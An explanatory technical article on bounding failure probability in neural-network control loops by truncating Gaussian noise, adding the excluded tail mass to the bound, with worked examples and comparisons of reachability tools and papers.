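# Truncating Gaussian noise in the reachability analysis of neural control systems

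## Neural control loops, Gaussian noise and reachable sets

Truncating Gaussian noise is a technique for bounding the probability that a machine controlled by a neural network, such as a drone, car or spacecraft, ends up in a dangerous state. The network runs in a loop. It takes the machine's current state (positions, speeds, angles) as input and outputs a command, the machine moves, and the new state goes back into the network. Gusts and bumps disturb the machine at every step, and engineers often model these disturbances as Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. The best-developed methods for checking such loops require disturbances to have a maximum size, but Gaussian noise has no maximum. The technique therefore cuts the noise off at a chosen size, runs the existing methods on what remains, and adds the probability of the discarded part to the bound on failure.

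### The closed loop and its failure probability

In discrete time the loop obeys

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) + w(t).

The vector x(t) holds the n numbers that describe the state at step t. The network π turns the state into a command, and the function f gives the state that would follow one step later without noise. The noise w(t) is drawn independently at every step. The plant is the machine without its controller, and the closed loop is the plant and network running together.

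An analysis covers a fixed number of steps T, the horizon, and needs a list of states that count as failures, the unsafe set. The failure probability is the probability that the closed loop enters the unsafe set at any step from 0 to T. Exact values are out of reach for most networks, so the aim is an upper bound. A bound is sound if it never lies below the true failure probability, and tight if it lies close to it. (The number 1 is always a sound bound, so soundness alone is worth little.)

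One loop small enough for pencil and paper will serve to compare the methods. Its state is a single number, and

x(t+1) = x(t) + π(x(t)) + w(t), with π(x) = −0.5 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x).

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and this network has two of them. The network's output equals −0.5x for every x, so the controller removes half of any deviation from zero and the loop reduces to x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). The noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.1. The loop starts at x(0) = 0, the horizon is T = 20, and a state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 0.6. A general-purpose verification tool must handle the two ReLUs as it would in any other network, but because the loop is linear, readers can compute the true answer and measure each method's error.

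### Pushing sets through the loop

If the noise could never exceed 0.1 in size, the reachable set at step t would be the set of all states the closed loop could be in at that step under any disturbances within that limit. Computing this set exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear plants and neural controllers, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set, and use each step's set as the input for the next.

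If none of these sets touches the unsafe set up to the horizon, the loop is safe, because every trajectory it can produce lies inside the computed sets. This proof covers infinitely many trajectories, which no finite number of simulations can do.

An overlap between the computed set and the unsafe set doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because the over-approximation may be loose. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore describes a procedure that returns "inconclusive" in that case rather than "unsafe". In a spacecraft-docking problem from a yearly friendly competition of verification tools, the simulated trajectories looked stable, but the set computed by the tool CORA exploded over time, and the verdict stayed "unknown" (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

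How loose the sets are depends first on their shape. An interval (in several dimensions, a box) bounds each coordinate above and below but does not record how the coordinates are related. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding a sum of fixed vectors to a centre point, with each vector multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. A star set has the same form, but linear inequalities may relate the coefficients to one another, so it can represent shapes that a zonotope cannot.

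The computed reachable set also depends on how sets are passed through the network. Bound propagation computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs by passing bounds on its inputs through it layer by layer. The weighted sums are linear and so easy to bound. The ReLU is exactly linear only if its input range [ℓ, u] lies wholly on one side of zero. If the range straddles zero, Li and colleagues bound the ReLU from above by the chord u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) and from below by a line αx, where any slope α between 0 and 1 is sound.

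In the small loop, when the state x lies in [−0.1, 0.1], the command π(x) lies in [−0.05, 0.05]. Plain interval arithmetic adds these intervals and puts x + π(x) in [−0.15, 0.15], but the true range is [−0.05, 0.05]. The computed interval is too wide because it includes sums of pairs that never occur, such as the state 0.1 with the command +0.05.

Linear bounds keep the state and the command connected. To bound x + π(x) from above, replace max(0, x) by its lower line, since it enters with a minus sign, and max(0, −x) by its chord. With α = 1 this gives

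x + π(x) ≤ x − 0.5x + 0.5(0.05 − 0.5x) = 0.25x + 0.025,

which is at most 0.05 on the interval. By symmetry the lower bound is −0.05, and the computed range is exact. With α = 0 the same calculation gives 0.75x + 0.025, hence ±0.1, which is sound but twice too wide. Tools therefore tune the slopes by gradient methods, and where that isn't enough they split the input range and bound each piece on its own.

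The difference grows with each step. With disturbances of at most 0.1, the linear bounds turn a half-width r into 0.5r + 0.1, so the half-widths go 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and never reach 0.2. This proves safety for any horizon. Plain intervals turn r into 1.5r + 0.1 and give 0.1, 0.25, 0.475, 0.8125. At the fourth step the set overlaps the unsafe region, so the analysis of the same loop is inconclusive.

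Star sets avoid this loss in another way. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a software tool built around them, expresses the plant's state and the control input in the same coefficients, which preserves the relation between the two. Greater precision takes more time, though. On 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, analysed without a plant, the exact star method decided one safety property for all 45 in 1,371 seconds. The approximate star method proved 29 of the networks safe in 52 seconds, and zonotopes proved 2 safe in 3 seconds. The tool also offers a still looser "relaxed" star. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), the relaxed star always contains the approximate star, which in turn contains the exact set. A safety proof that uses a looser set is therefore still valid, although the set may be too large to prove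 some properties that hold.

### What current tools assume about disturbances

According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early attempts to join a network verifier to a separate plant analyser often produced large over-approximation errors. Tools now pass more of the relation between state and command between the two analyses. Four of them took part in the 2026 competition. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes, for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, each consisting of a polynomial and an interval that covers its error. JuliaReach pairs Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. The competition's controllers were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

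One of the twelve benchmarks, a simple car model named Unicycle, includes an explicit error term w, which has an unknown value between −0.0001 and 0.0001 and is added to the car's acceleration. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same benchmark with the same limits. In 2026 CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each verified it in 7 to 11 seconds. JuliaReach modelled w as a constant with an unknown value, but a proof for a constant w does not cover an error that changes from step to step, as noise does.

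Akinwande and colleagues allow for such changes with a set E of admissible perturbations, from which the loop may receive a different member at every step. A fast version of their analysis encloses the state in a new box after each step. A slower version carries linear bounds in the initial state and all the perturbations through the whole horizon, so it tracks how an early disturbance affects several later states. On discrete-time versions of the competition's 2025 benchmarks, their tool certified six of the eight specifications that hold. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) makes reachability analysis fast enough for a robot to use while it plans, in systems of up to 72 dimensions. Its guarantees are also for bounded uncertainty.

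All of this work models the disturbance as a set of possible values, without specifying how often it takes them.

### Why Gaussian noise breaks the method

A Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ has the density

p(w) = exp(−w² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

The Gaussian density falls off quickly as w grows but is never zero, so every interval of positive length has positive probability. In *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) illustrate this with the simple system x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), whose reachable set after one step is the whole space.

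With a neural controller, the reachable set is still the whole state space. The noise enters after the network has issued its command, so a single draw can move the system to any state, whatever the command was. Any over-approximation must contain the reachable set, so it is also the whole space and overlaps every unsafe set at the first step. Better relaxations or finer splitting can't help, because the system really can reach those states. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024), by the same three authors, notes that any bounded safe set counts as unsafe by this standard.

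The set-based analysis does not account for how rarely the extreme draws occur. The tail mass at k standard deviations is the probability that |w| exceeds kσ. For a single Gaussian variable, it equals 2(1 − Φ(k)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

| k | Size of the noise when σ = 0.1 | Two-sided tail mass | Roughly one draw in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4.55 × 10⁻² | 22 |
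| 3 | 0.3 | 2.70 × 10⁻³ | 370 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 15,800 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 million |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 507 million |

Each additional standard deviation divides the tail mass by a larger factor than the one before. The factor is about 17 from two to three standard deviations and about 290 from five to six. In the small loop, which starts at zero, a draw has to fall beyond six standard deviations to push the state past 0.6 in the first step. In later steps, several moderate draws in the same direction can together push it past 0.6.

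### One step or the whole trajectory

Once a guarantee is a matter of probability, it has to specify what the probability refers to. A probabilistic reachable set contains the state at one given step with at least a stated probability, say 99.9 percent. Safety over a horizon asks for more. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, define it as

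P(x(t) is in the safe set for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the failure probability that the engineer will tolerate. The words "for all t" stand inside the probability, so the statement is about whole trajectories.

Suppose that a loop is in its safe set with probability exactly 99.9 percent at each of 20 steps. The share of runs that fail still depends on how the excursions are spread across runs. One run in a thousand fails if the same runs leave the safe set at every step, but 20 in a thousand fail if no run leaves it more than once.

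Without further information, an analyst has to assume the worst case and can do so with the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound is always sound, but Liu, Jafarpour and Chen warn in the 2025 paper that it can be conservative over long horizons.

In the small loop, the slack comes from the correlation between successive states. Because the loop is linear, its state at each step is exactly Gaussian. The variance is 0.01 after the first step, and each later step keeps a quarter of the previous variance and adds another 0.01, so the standard deviation rises from 0.1 and levels off at about 0.1155. These distributions are enough to compute any single-step probability. But x(t+1) also carries over half of x(t), so a large deviation tends to be followed by another, and some trajectories are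 unsafe at consecutive steps. The failure probability over the horizon therefore lies above the largest of the twenty single-step probabilities and below their sum, which counts those trajectories more than once.

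## Excluding rare noise and adding its probability to the failure bound

Adding up the probabilities that the state is unsafe at each step requires the state's distribution, which usually cannot be computed for a nonlinear loop. The noise distribution is known because it is part of the model. Truncation therefore applies the union bound to the noise instead, and uses a set-based analysis for the noise values that remain.

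### The inequality and its proof

For each step t from 0 to T − 1, choose a confidence region W(t), a bounded set that contains the noise w(t) with high probability. Let F be the event that the loop enters the unsafe set at some step up to T, and let G be the event that every draw of noise lies in its region. Then

P(F) ≤ P(F and G) + P(not G),

P(not G) ≤ P(w(0) ∉ W(0)) + P(w(1) ∉ W(1)) + … + P(w(T−1) ∉ W(T−1)).

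In a run that fails, either all the noise stayed in its regions or some of it didn't, so P(F) = P(F and G) + P(F and not G). The last term is at most P(not G), because "F and not G" is a special case of "not G", and this gives the first line.

The second line follows from counting the draws in a run that fall outside their regions. Whenever G fails, this count is at least one, so P(not G) is at most the expected count. Expectations add even when variables are dependent, so the expected count is the sum of the tail masses. The union bound therefore still holds when gusts last for several steps.

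To bound P(F and G), the set-based analysis uses W(t) as the set of admissible disturbances at step t. If the computed sets avoid the unsafe set up to the horizon, no noise sequence inside the regions leads to failure, so P(F and G) is zero and the failure probability is at most the sum of the tail masses. If the analysis is inconclusive, P(F and G) remains unknown and the argument gives only the trivial bound of 1.

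The network doesn't appear in the sum and affects only whether the loop is safe under bounded disturbances. The guarantee also covers whole trajectories because, when G occurs, the states at all steps lie in their computed sets simultaneously, so the bound doesn't need a second union bound over the states.

The argument is common in control theory. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on probabilistic reachability, present it as a baseline for their own method. They start with a tolerated probability δ rather than a radius, divide δ equally among t steps, and compute the radius that the noise at each step exceeds with probability at most δ/t. They then bound how far the noisy trajectory can drift from the noise-free one. If one step of the system stretches distances by at most a factor L and the noise is at most b in size, two trajectories that are a distance d apart will be at most Ld + b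 apart after the step.

### The small loop at three standard deviations

In the small loop, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) with σ = 0.1, a truncation level of k = 3 gives the region [−0.3, 0.3] at every step. The linear bounds on the network turn a half-width r into 0.5r + 0.3. (The stretching argument gives the same rule here, with L = 0.5 and b = 0.3.) Starting from zero, the half-widths are 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625 and so on, or in general

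r(t) = 0.6 × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ),

which stays below 0.6 at every step. The set analysis therefore proves safety for all noise in the regions. Each of the twenty draws has a tail mass of 0.0027, so

P(F) ≤ 20 × 0.0027 = 0.054, or 5.4 per cent.

Because the draws in this loop are independent, the exact chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)²⁰, or 5.26 per cent. If a single gust lasted for the whole run, so that all twenty draws were the same, the chance would be only 0.27 per cent. The union bound of 5.4 per cent holds under any form of dependence and is only slightly above the exact chance here.

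With plain interval arithmetic, the half-width is already 0.75 at the second step, so the method gives no bound. A sharper set analysis can justify the 5.4 per cent failure bound if it succeeds, but it can't lower that figure at a fixed k.

The bound is sound but very loose. The true failure probability is at most about 3.7 in a million, the sum of the twenty single-step probabilities of |x| > 0.6. The set analysis shows that every run that fails contains a draw beyond 0.3. The inequality counts every run with such a draw as a failure, but fewer than one in 14,000 of them fail.

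### What has to be true

The proof uses very little probability theory, but it relies on several assumptions about the noise and the set analysis, any of which can fail in practice.

The noise distribution must be accurate, especially in the tails. Suppose the true standard deviation in the small loop is 0.12 instead of 0.1. The limit of 0.3 then lies at 2.5 standard deviations, where the tail mass is 0.0124, and the sum over twenty steps is 24.8 per cent. This 20 per cent increase in σ multiplies the bound by 4.6. The set analysis would not reveal the mistake, because it uses only the interval [−0.3, 0.3].

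Conditions can also change after the analysis. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) had a small quadrotor learn to fly near the ground, with a safety controller that could take over. This controller relied on a bound on unmodelled forces, which the software inferred from earlier flight data. When the researchers turned on a fan, it produced a force unlike any in those data, and the computed safe manoeuvres no longer ruled out a crash. They therefore had the software keep comparing new measurements with the bound and hand control to the safety controller as soon as confidence in the bound dropped. With this check, the quadrotor backed away from the disturbed region.

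The value used for the tail mass must be an upper bound, not an estimate. This is easy for a Gaussian with a known standard deviation, because the analyst can compute the tail mass and round it up. It is harder when the tail mass comes from data. Among 1,000 recorded draws of Gaussian noise, 2.7 on average lie beyond three standard deviations, but about one such record in fifteen contains none. From a record with none, an analyst who used the observed frequency would report a failure probability of zero. The upper limit on the tail mass for that record is 0.0030 at 95 per cent confidence, which adds 6.0 per cent to the failure bound over twenty steps. The confidence level then becomes part of the guarantee, because a record can be unrepresentative.

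The set analysis must cover every noise sequence in the regions, not just the constant ones. Suppose a controller overcorrects, so that x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) + w(t), and the state starts at zero. A constant disturbance of 0.3 moves the state to 0.3, 0.15 and then 0.225, and never beyond 0.3. A disturbance that alternates between 0.3 and −0.3 moves it to 0.3, −0.45 and then 0.525, with its magnitude approaching 0.6. An analysis that treated w as an unknown constant would therefore understate the reachable set by half. Simulating many sequences from the regions doesn't establish the premise that P(F and G) is zero either, because that requires that no sequence leads to failure.

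Finally, the regions may depend on the past but not on the noise still to come. An analyst may use a wider region when the machine is moving fast, or fit the region to the latest measurements. What matters is that, given everything that happened before step t, the probability of w(t) falling outside the chosen region is at most the stated tail mass. Averaging over all possible pasts then gives the same bound, and the proof goes through. (The set analysis has to allow for every region that the rule might choose.)

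If the choice of region for a step depends on the noise drawn at that step, the region's tail mass may no longer bound the probability that the noise falls outside it. Suppose the range of the noise is divided into 100 slices, each with a probability of 1 per cent, and each of 100 regions omits a different slice. Any of these regions, chosen in advance, has a tail mass of 1 per cent. But if the choice depends on the coming draw, it could always be the region that omits the slice into which the draw falls, and the noise would then be outside every time. A milder version of this mistake is to fit the region for a step to a recording that includes that step, and then use its tail mass as if it had been fixed beforehand.

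### Uncertain starting states and noisy sensors

Other random quantities enter the bound in the same way. Suppose that the starting state x(0) is uncertain, and that the network receives x(t) + v(t), where v(t) is sensor noise. The analyst chooses a region X(0) for the starting state and regions V(t) for the sensor noise. If the set analysis proves safety for all starting states, disturbances and sensor errors in their regions, then

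P(F) ≤ P(x(0) ∉ X(0)) + Σ P(w(t) ∉ W(t)) + Σ P(v(t) ∉ V(t)),

with both sums running from t = 0 to T − 1. The proof is the same as before, with a longer list of draws. Again, these quantities need not be independent of one another.

Suppose the starting state in the small loop is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, truncated at three standard deviations. The half-widths are 0.15, 0.375, 0.4875 and so on, still below 0.6. Truncating the starting state adds its tail probability to the failure bound, which rises from 5.4 to 5.7 per cent.

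Sensor noise weakens the guarantee more. If the state again starts at exactly zero and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise limit at three standard deviations is 0.06. The controller removes half of the measured deviation, so half of the sensor error enters the state. Even in an exact analysis, the half-width r now becomes 0.5r + 0.33 at each step. It takes the values 0.33, 0.495, 0.5775 and 0.619, crossing the limit at the fourth step. Narrowing the region for w to 2.7 standard deviations restores the proof but raises the tail mass of w to 0.0069. The sensor noise has a tail mass of 0.0027, so the bound is 20 × (0.0069 + 0.0027), or 19.3 per cent. Sensor noise increases the bound by adding its own tail mass and by forcing a narrower region for w.

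The starting state is drawn only once, so it contributes to the failure bound only once, whereas noise drawn anew at every step contributes at every step. Any other unknown quantity that stays fixed during a run also contributes only once. Cao and Coogan, in *Safe and Performant Control via Efficient Overapproximation of the Reachable Set*, study disturbances that are an unknown but fixed function of the state. If a pair of bounds encloses this function over the whole state space with probability p, the reachable set computed from the bounds is valid with probability at least p, however long the horizon.

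The case study also shows the risk of ignoring the excluded probability. A car has to reach a goal next to an obstacle on a road with an unknown friction coefficient. One plan considered only coefficients between 0.175 and 0.3, a range that contains the true value with probability 25 per cent. The plan was safe within that range, since the computed reachable sets didn't touch the obstacle. In 1,000 simulated runs with coefficients from the full distribution, the car hit the obstacle 256 times, which is within the 75 per cent bound that the inequality gives. A second plan, based on the full range of coefficients, never hit the obstacle but reached the goal in only 580 runs, compared with 719 for the first plan.

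The proof above depends on the bound holding over the whole state space. Fisac and colleagues also treat the unmodelled force as a fixed function of the state, but they set their bound to hold at each single state with a chosen probability. For one state, they split the probability as in the proof above. If the bound is correct there with probability q, the safety controller keeps the local margin of safety from shrinking with probability at least q. But a flight passes through many states, and a bound that is 99 per cent reliable at each of them may be much less reliable at all of them together. A lasting guarantee requires the bound to hold at every point of a surface in the state space, and the numerical methods available to the team could evaluate such joint probabilities efficiently for only about 25 points. The team therefore also offers a faster check at the current state alone, which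 guarantees safety only locally.

### Three procedures with one name

"Truncation" can refer to three different procedures. All three run the same set analysis on the same bounded region, but they support different claims about a machine with Gaussian noise.

In the first method, described above, the analyst excludes the event that some noise falls outside its region and adds the probability of that event to the failure bound. The noise remains Gaussian.

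In the second procedure, the analyst replaces the Gaussian by a truncated Gaussian, which is restricted to the region and rescaled so that its total probability is one. With independent draws, this amounts to conditioning on G. The result is P(F given G), the failure probability among runs in which no draw leaves its region. Write q for P(not G). Splitting P(F) according to whether G occurs, and rearranging, gives

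P(F) − P(F given G) = q × [P(F given not G) − P(F given G)].

The bracketed term is at most 1, so conditioning understates the failure probability by at most q. It overstates the probability if runs with extreme noise fail less often than the others.

The same limit can be expressed without reference to a particular loop by using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Truncation removes the density outside the region and rescaling raises it inside, so the two distributions differ most on the event "not G". This event has probability q under the Gaussian and zero under the truncated Gaussian, so the distance is exactly q. At k = 3, the distance is 0.0027 for a single draw and 0.0526 for the sequence of twenty draws that determines whether the loop fails.

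Some loops reach this limit. Doubling the weights in the small network gives π(x) = −x, so the controller removes the whole deviation at every step and the loop becomes x(t+1) = w(t). If a state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 0.3, this loop fails exactly when some draw exceeds three standard deviations in magnitude, which happens in 5.26 per cent of runs with Gaussian noise and never with truncated noise.

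The third procedure assumes that the real noise never leaves the region, which is a factual claim about the machine rather than a step in a calculation. If the claim is true, the failure probability is zero whenever the set analysis succeeds. If the noise is actually Gaussian, the reported zero can be too low by up to q, as with conditioning.

| Treatment of noise beyond 0.3 | Small loop, unsafe beyond 0.6 | Loop with full correction, unsafe beyond 0.3 |
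| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude it and add its probability | at most 5.4% | at most 5.4% |
| Condition on its absence | 0 | 0 |
| Assume that it cannot occur | 0 | 0 |
| True value with Gaussian noise | below 0.0004% | 5.26% |

The zero failure probabilities are nearly correct for the small loop but far too low for the other one. The set analysis succeeds in both cases, so it does not reveal this difference. Adding q back corrects either procedure. For conditioning, the corrected bound is P(F given G) × (1 − q) + q. When the set analysis has shown that P(F given G) is zero, this equals q, which is the bound from the first procedure.

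### Two methods that assume bounded noise

*Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (Rober, Mahesh and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety check that runs while a vehicle is moving. The disturbance is Gaussian, with an unknown mean and standard deviation that drift slowly. An estimator infers both from a window of recent measurements. The method then truncates the estimated Gaussian at γ standard deviations, widens the resulting range at each future step to allow for drift, and runs bound propagation over the horizon. If no computed set touches the unsafe region, it issues a certificate.

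The theorem assumes that the disturbance is "truncated at γ standard deviations". According to the accompanying text, γ = 3 means assuming that all samples fall within three standard deviations. The algorithm treats the estimate of the vehicle's current state the same way. Rober and colleagues never add the probability of the excluded values to a failure bound, so the certificate is a yes or no.

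The theorem therefore assumes that the vehicle's disturbance stays within γ standard deviations and drifts no faster than a stated rate, that the current state lies in the computed box, and that the estimated mean and standard deviation are accurate at the moment of the check. Under these assumptions, the computed sets contain every possible state up to the horizon. The theorem gives no probability of failure for untruncated Gaussian noise.

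The method covers more noise sequences than its equations suggest. It computes the range of disturbances at each step from the range at the previous step, and an analysis that tracked this dependence exactly would cover only disturbances that change slowly. But the method encloses the state and disturbance in a new box after every step, which discards the dependence. Any value in the current range can therefore follow any value in the previous one, as random noise requires.

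Adding the missing probability would raise the failure bound considerably. In a trial with an unmanned boat, the team computed 20 reachable sets over a horizon of 8 seconds. If noise acts on the boat's three velocity components and γ is 3, the value in the paper's example (the value used in the trials isn't reported), the noise contributes 60 tail masses of 0.0027. The six components of the state estimate contribute another six, which brings the total to 17.8 per cent for a single certificate.

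Even this figure would not be a rigorous bound, because the mean and standard deviation are sample estimates from a short window, and for a nonlinear boat the uncertainty of the state estimate comes from a linear approximation. The trials also included sudden faults, including a simulation in which both thrusters dropped to half their effectiveness. The reachable sets adapted once the estimates reflected the change, but a certificate issued just before the fault covers it only if the jump stays within the assumed rate of drift.

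*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses bounded noise more explicitly, in a method for keeping robots safe while they learn. Its safety filter checks each action proposed by a learning agent and, where necessary, replaces it with the closest action that keeps the predicted reachable sets within the safety limits. The predictions come from several neural networks trained on data, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next state.

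The networks' noise is Gaussian, but the equation for the real environment confines the noise to a ball of fixed radius. The main theorem states that a tube of ellipsoids around the predicted path contains every state the environment can reach under this bounded noise. The theorem also requires the networks' mean predictions to be unbiased and their noise estimates not to be too small in the part of the state space where the filter operates. Under further assumptions, the system provably meets its safety limits at all future times. This guarantee could not hold for Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, because a draw large enough to push the system out of the set would eventually occur.

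Frauenknecht and colleagues test the theorem on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They draw the noise from a four-dimensional Gaussian and truncate it at the 99 per cent quantile of the chi-square distribution, the distribution of the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector. This keeps noise vectors up to about 3.6 standard deviations long. The tube contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories.

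This is good evidence for the theorem as stated, since the simulated noise was bounded, but not for a claim about Gaussian noise, because the simulator never produced the draws that the theorem excludes. With an ordinary Gaussian, one draw in a hundred would fall outside the ball. Over the 15 steps that the filter looks ahead in the cart-and-pole task, the union bound would add 15 percentage points to the bound on the failure probability.

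The experiments in which agents learned used a simpler filter. It predicts an approximate Gaussian distribution for the state at each future step and truncates that distribution, rather than the noise, at a chosen probability. After searching over settings, the authors chose 70 per cent for a pendulum, 95 per cent for the cart and pole, and 40 per cent for a drone. Under the filter's approximate distribution, the drone's state therefore has a 60 per cent probability of lying outside the predicted set at a given step, and a union bound over its nine-step horizon would exceed 100 per cent and guarantee nothing. The authors state that their simplifications "break the formal guarantees". The support for this version is empirical, in that agents using it violated the safety limits less often during training than agents using an earlier neural-network filter.

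### When a physical limit justifies the assumption

Sometimes the noise really is bounded, and the Gaussian is the approximation. Fisac and colleagues note that engineers commonly use Gaussian distributions for quantities they know to be bounded. For example, a digital sensor's rounding error is at most half of its smallest step while the reading is in range, and a motor can't deliver more than its maximum torque. If the confidence region contains the whole physical range, the excluded noise has zero probability and doesn't increase the failure bound.

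A hard limit on the noise must come from the mechanism that produces it. A cutoff at three standard deviations comes from a fitted curve, and the largest recorded value could still be exceeded. The limit must also hold in all the conditions the guarantee is meant to cover. For example, a motor's maximum torque limits the force the motor can apply, but not the force of a fan or a gust of wind.

A limit far out in the tails has almost no effect on the calculation. In one numerical example, Liu and colleagues model a market in which random shocks move a price of about 9.2. They call the shocks truncated Gaussian noise, but they clip them, replacing any shock larger than 5 per cent of the current price with the 5 per cent figure. The standard deviation of the shocks is about 0.0032, so the limit of 0.46 is some 145 standard deviations out and the clipping never matters in practice.

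A physical limit on the noise removes the added failure probability only if the limit lies within the region used in the analysis. If the noise in the small loop can't exceed 0.3 in magnitude, the loop is certain to be safe. If the limit is 0.5, the analysis at k = 3 still leaves out noise between 0.3 and 0.5. For a Gaussian truncated at 0.5, that range has a probability of 0.0027 per draw, the same as before to four decimal places, so the bound stays at 5.4 per cent.

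## Confidence regions in many dimensions and over many time steps

The small loop has one noise value per step, so its confidence region is an interval. A drone or a car has several states, and its noise w(t) is a vector of n numbers with a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances σᵢ² of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how strongly pairs of coordinates vary together. The analyst has to choose a shape for the region as well as a size, and the shape affects how much noise the region excludes. In four dimensions, a region of "three standard deviations" excludes about 1.1 per cent of the noise if it is a box and about 6.1 per cent if it is an ellipsoid.

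### Shapes and their tail masses

The simplest region is a box that limits each coordinate separately, |wᵢ| ≤ kσᵢ. Each coordinate has a tail mass of 2(1 − Φ(k)), so by the union bound the tail mass of the box is at most 2n(1 − Φ(k)). If the coordinates are independent, it is exactly

1 − (2Φ(k) − 1)ⁿ.

This expression is still an upper bound when the coordinates are correlated because of the Gaussian correlation inequality, which Kousik (2026) uses in *Zonotents* for reachable sets that carry a probability density. If two convex sets are symmetric about the mean of a Gaussian, the probability of landing in both is at least the product of the two separate probabilities. Applying this to one coordinate limit after another gives the bound.

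Such a box ignores correlation, which can make it much too large. Suppose a gust disturbs two coordinates at once, each with standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. We can measure distance from the centre in standard deviations, taking the correlation into account. At k = 3, the corner (3, 3) is then about 3.1 from the centre and the corner (3, −3) is about 13.4, but the set analysis has to prove safety for both.

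Whitening removes the correlation first. Write Σ = LLᵀ for some square matrix L and set y = L⁻¹w. The coordinates of y are independent with standard deviation 1, and a box |yⱼ| ≤ k in these whitened coordinates has a tail mass of exactly 1 − (2Φ(k) − 1)ⁿ, whatever Σ is. To exclude a tail mass of ζ, the size has to be

k = Φ⁻¹(½ + ½(1 − ζ)^(1/n)).

In the original coordinates, this region is a slanted box with volume (2k)ⁿ√(det Σ). In the gust example, its area is 44 per cent of the upright box's. Many matrices L satisfy Σ = LLᵀ, giving rotated versions of the region with the same probability and volume. Kousik's software tries six of these versions and keeps the one that encloses the current reachable set most tightly.

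An ellipsoid limits the whole vector at once, through wᵀΣ⁻¹w ≤ k². The left side equals the squared length of y, which has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, so the tail mass is 1 − F(k²), where F is that distribution's cumulative function. For n = 4 the formula is short:

tail mass = (1 + k²/2) exp(−k²/2).

*Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) calls ellipsoids the best option for Gaussian noise because they follow the shape of the density. This is correct if the aim is the smallest volume. The ellipsoid contains exactly the points where the density is above some level, so no other region of the same probability is smaller.

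The case n = 4 shows why the aim matters. To exclude 0.1 per cent of the noise, the box needs k ≈ 3.66 and the ellipsoid k ≈ 4.30. The box is narrower in every coordinate, but its corners, where all four whitened coordinates reach their limits, lie 3.66 × √4 ≈ 7.3 standard deviations from the mean, and its volume is 1.7 times that of the ellipsoid. This ratio grows with dimension. Kousik computed boxes of this kind in simulated linear systems and found them 1.1 times as large as the 99.9 per cent ellipsoid in two dimensions and 13.9 times as large in ten.

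Some methods need a ball, ‖w‖ ≤ r. The stretching argument from the previous section, which bounds how far a noisy trajectory can drift from a noise-free one, uses only the length of the noise vector. Liu and colleagues take their radius from a norm-concentration inequality, a bound on the length of a random vector. It holds for sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose tails shrink at least as fast as those of a Gaussian with a stated variance σ². With probability at least 1 − δ,

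‖w‖ ≤ σ √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ)),

where ε₁ and ε₂ depend on a parameter ε between 0 and 1 that the analyst may tune. With the constants in the 2024 paper, the best radius for n = 4 and δ = 0.001 is about 6.9σ. Liu and colleagues adopt sharper constants in the 2025 paper, ε₁ = log(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε², which bring it down to 5.02σ. The exact Gaussian value is 4.30σ, so the weaker assumption now costs 17 per cent in radius.

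A ball has the same radius in every direction, so σ must be large enough for the noisiest one. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the other three have 0.1, the ball is ten times too wide in three directions. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (Ao, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by describing sub-Gaussian noise with a matrix instead of a single variance, which gives an ellipsoid. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) restates the ellipsoid's squared radius as n(1 + s), where s solves s − log(1 + s) = (2/n) log(1/δ). For n = 4 and δ = 0.001 the radius is again 5.02, because optimising ε in the sharper ball formula leads to the same equation.

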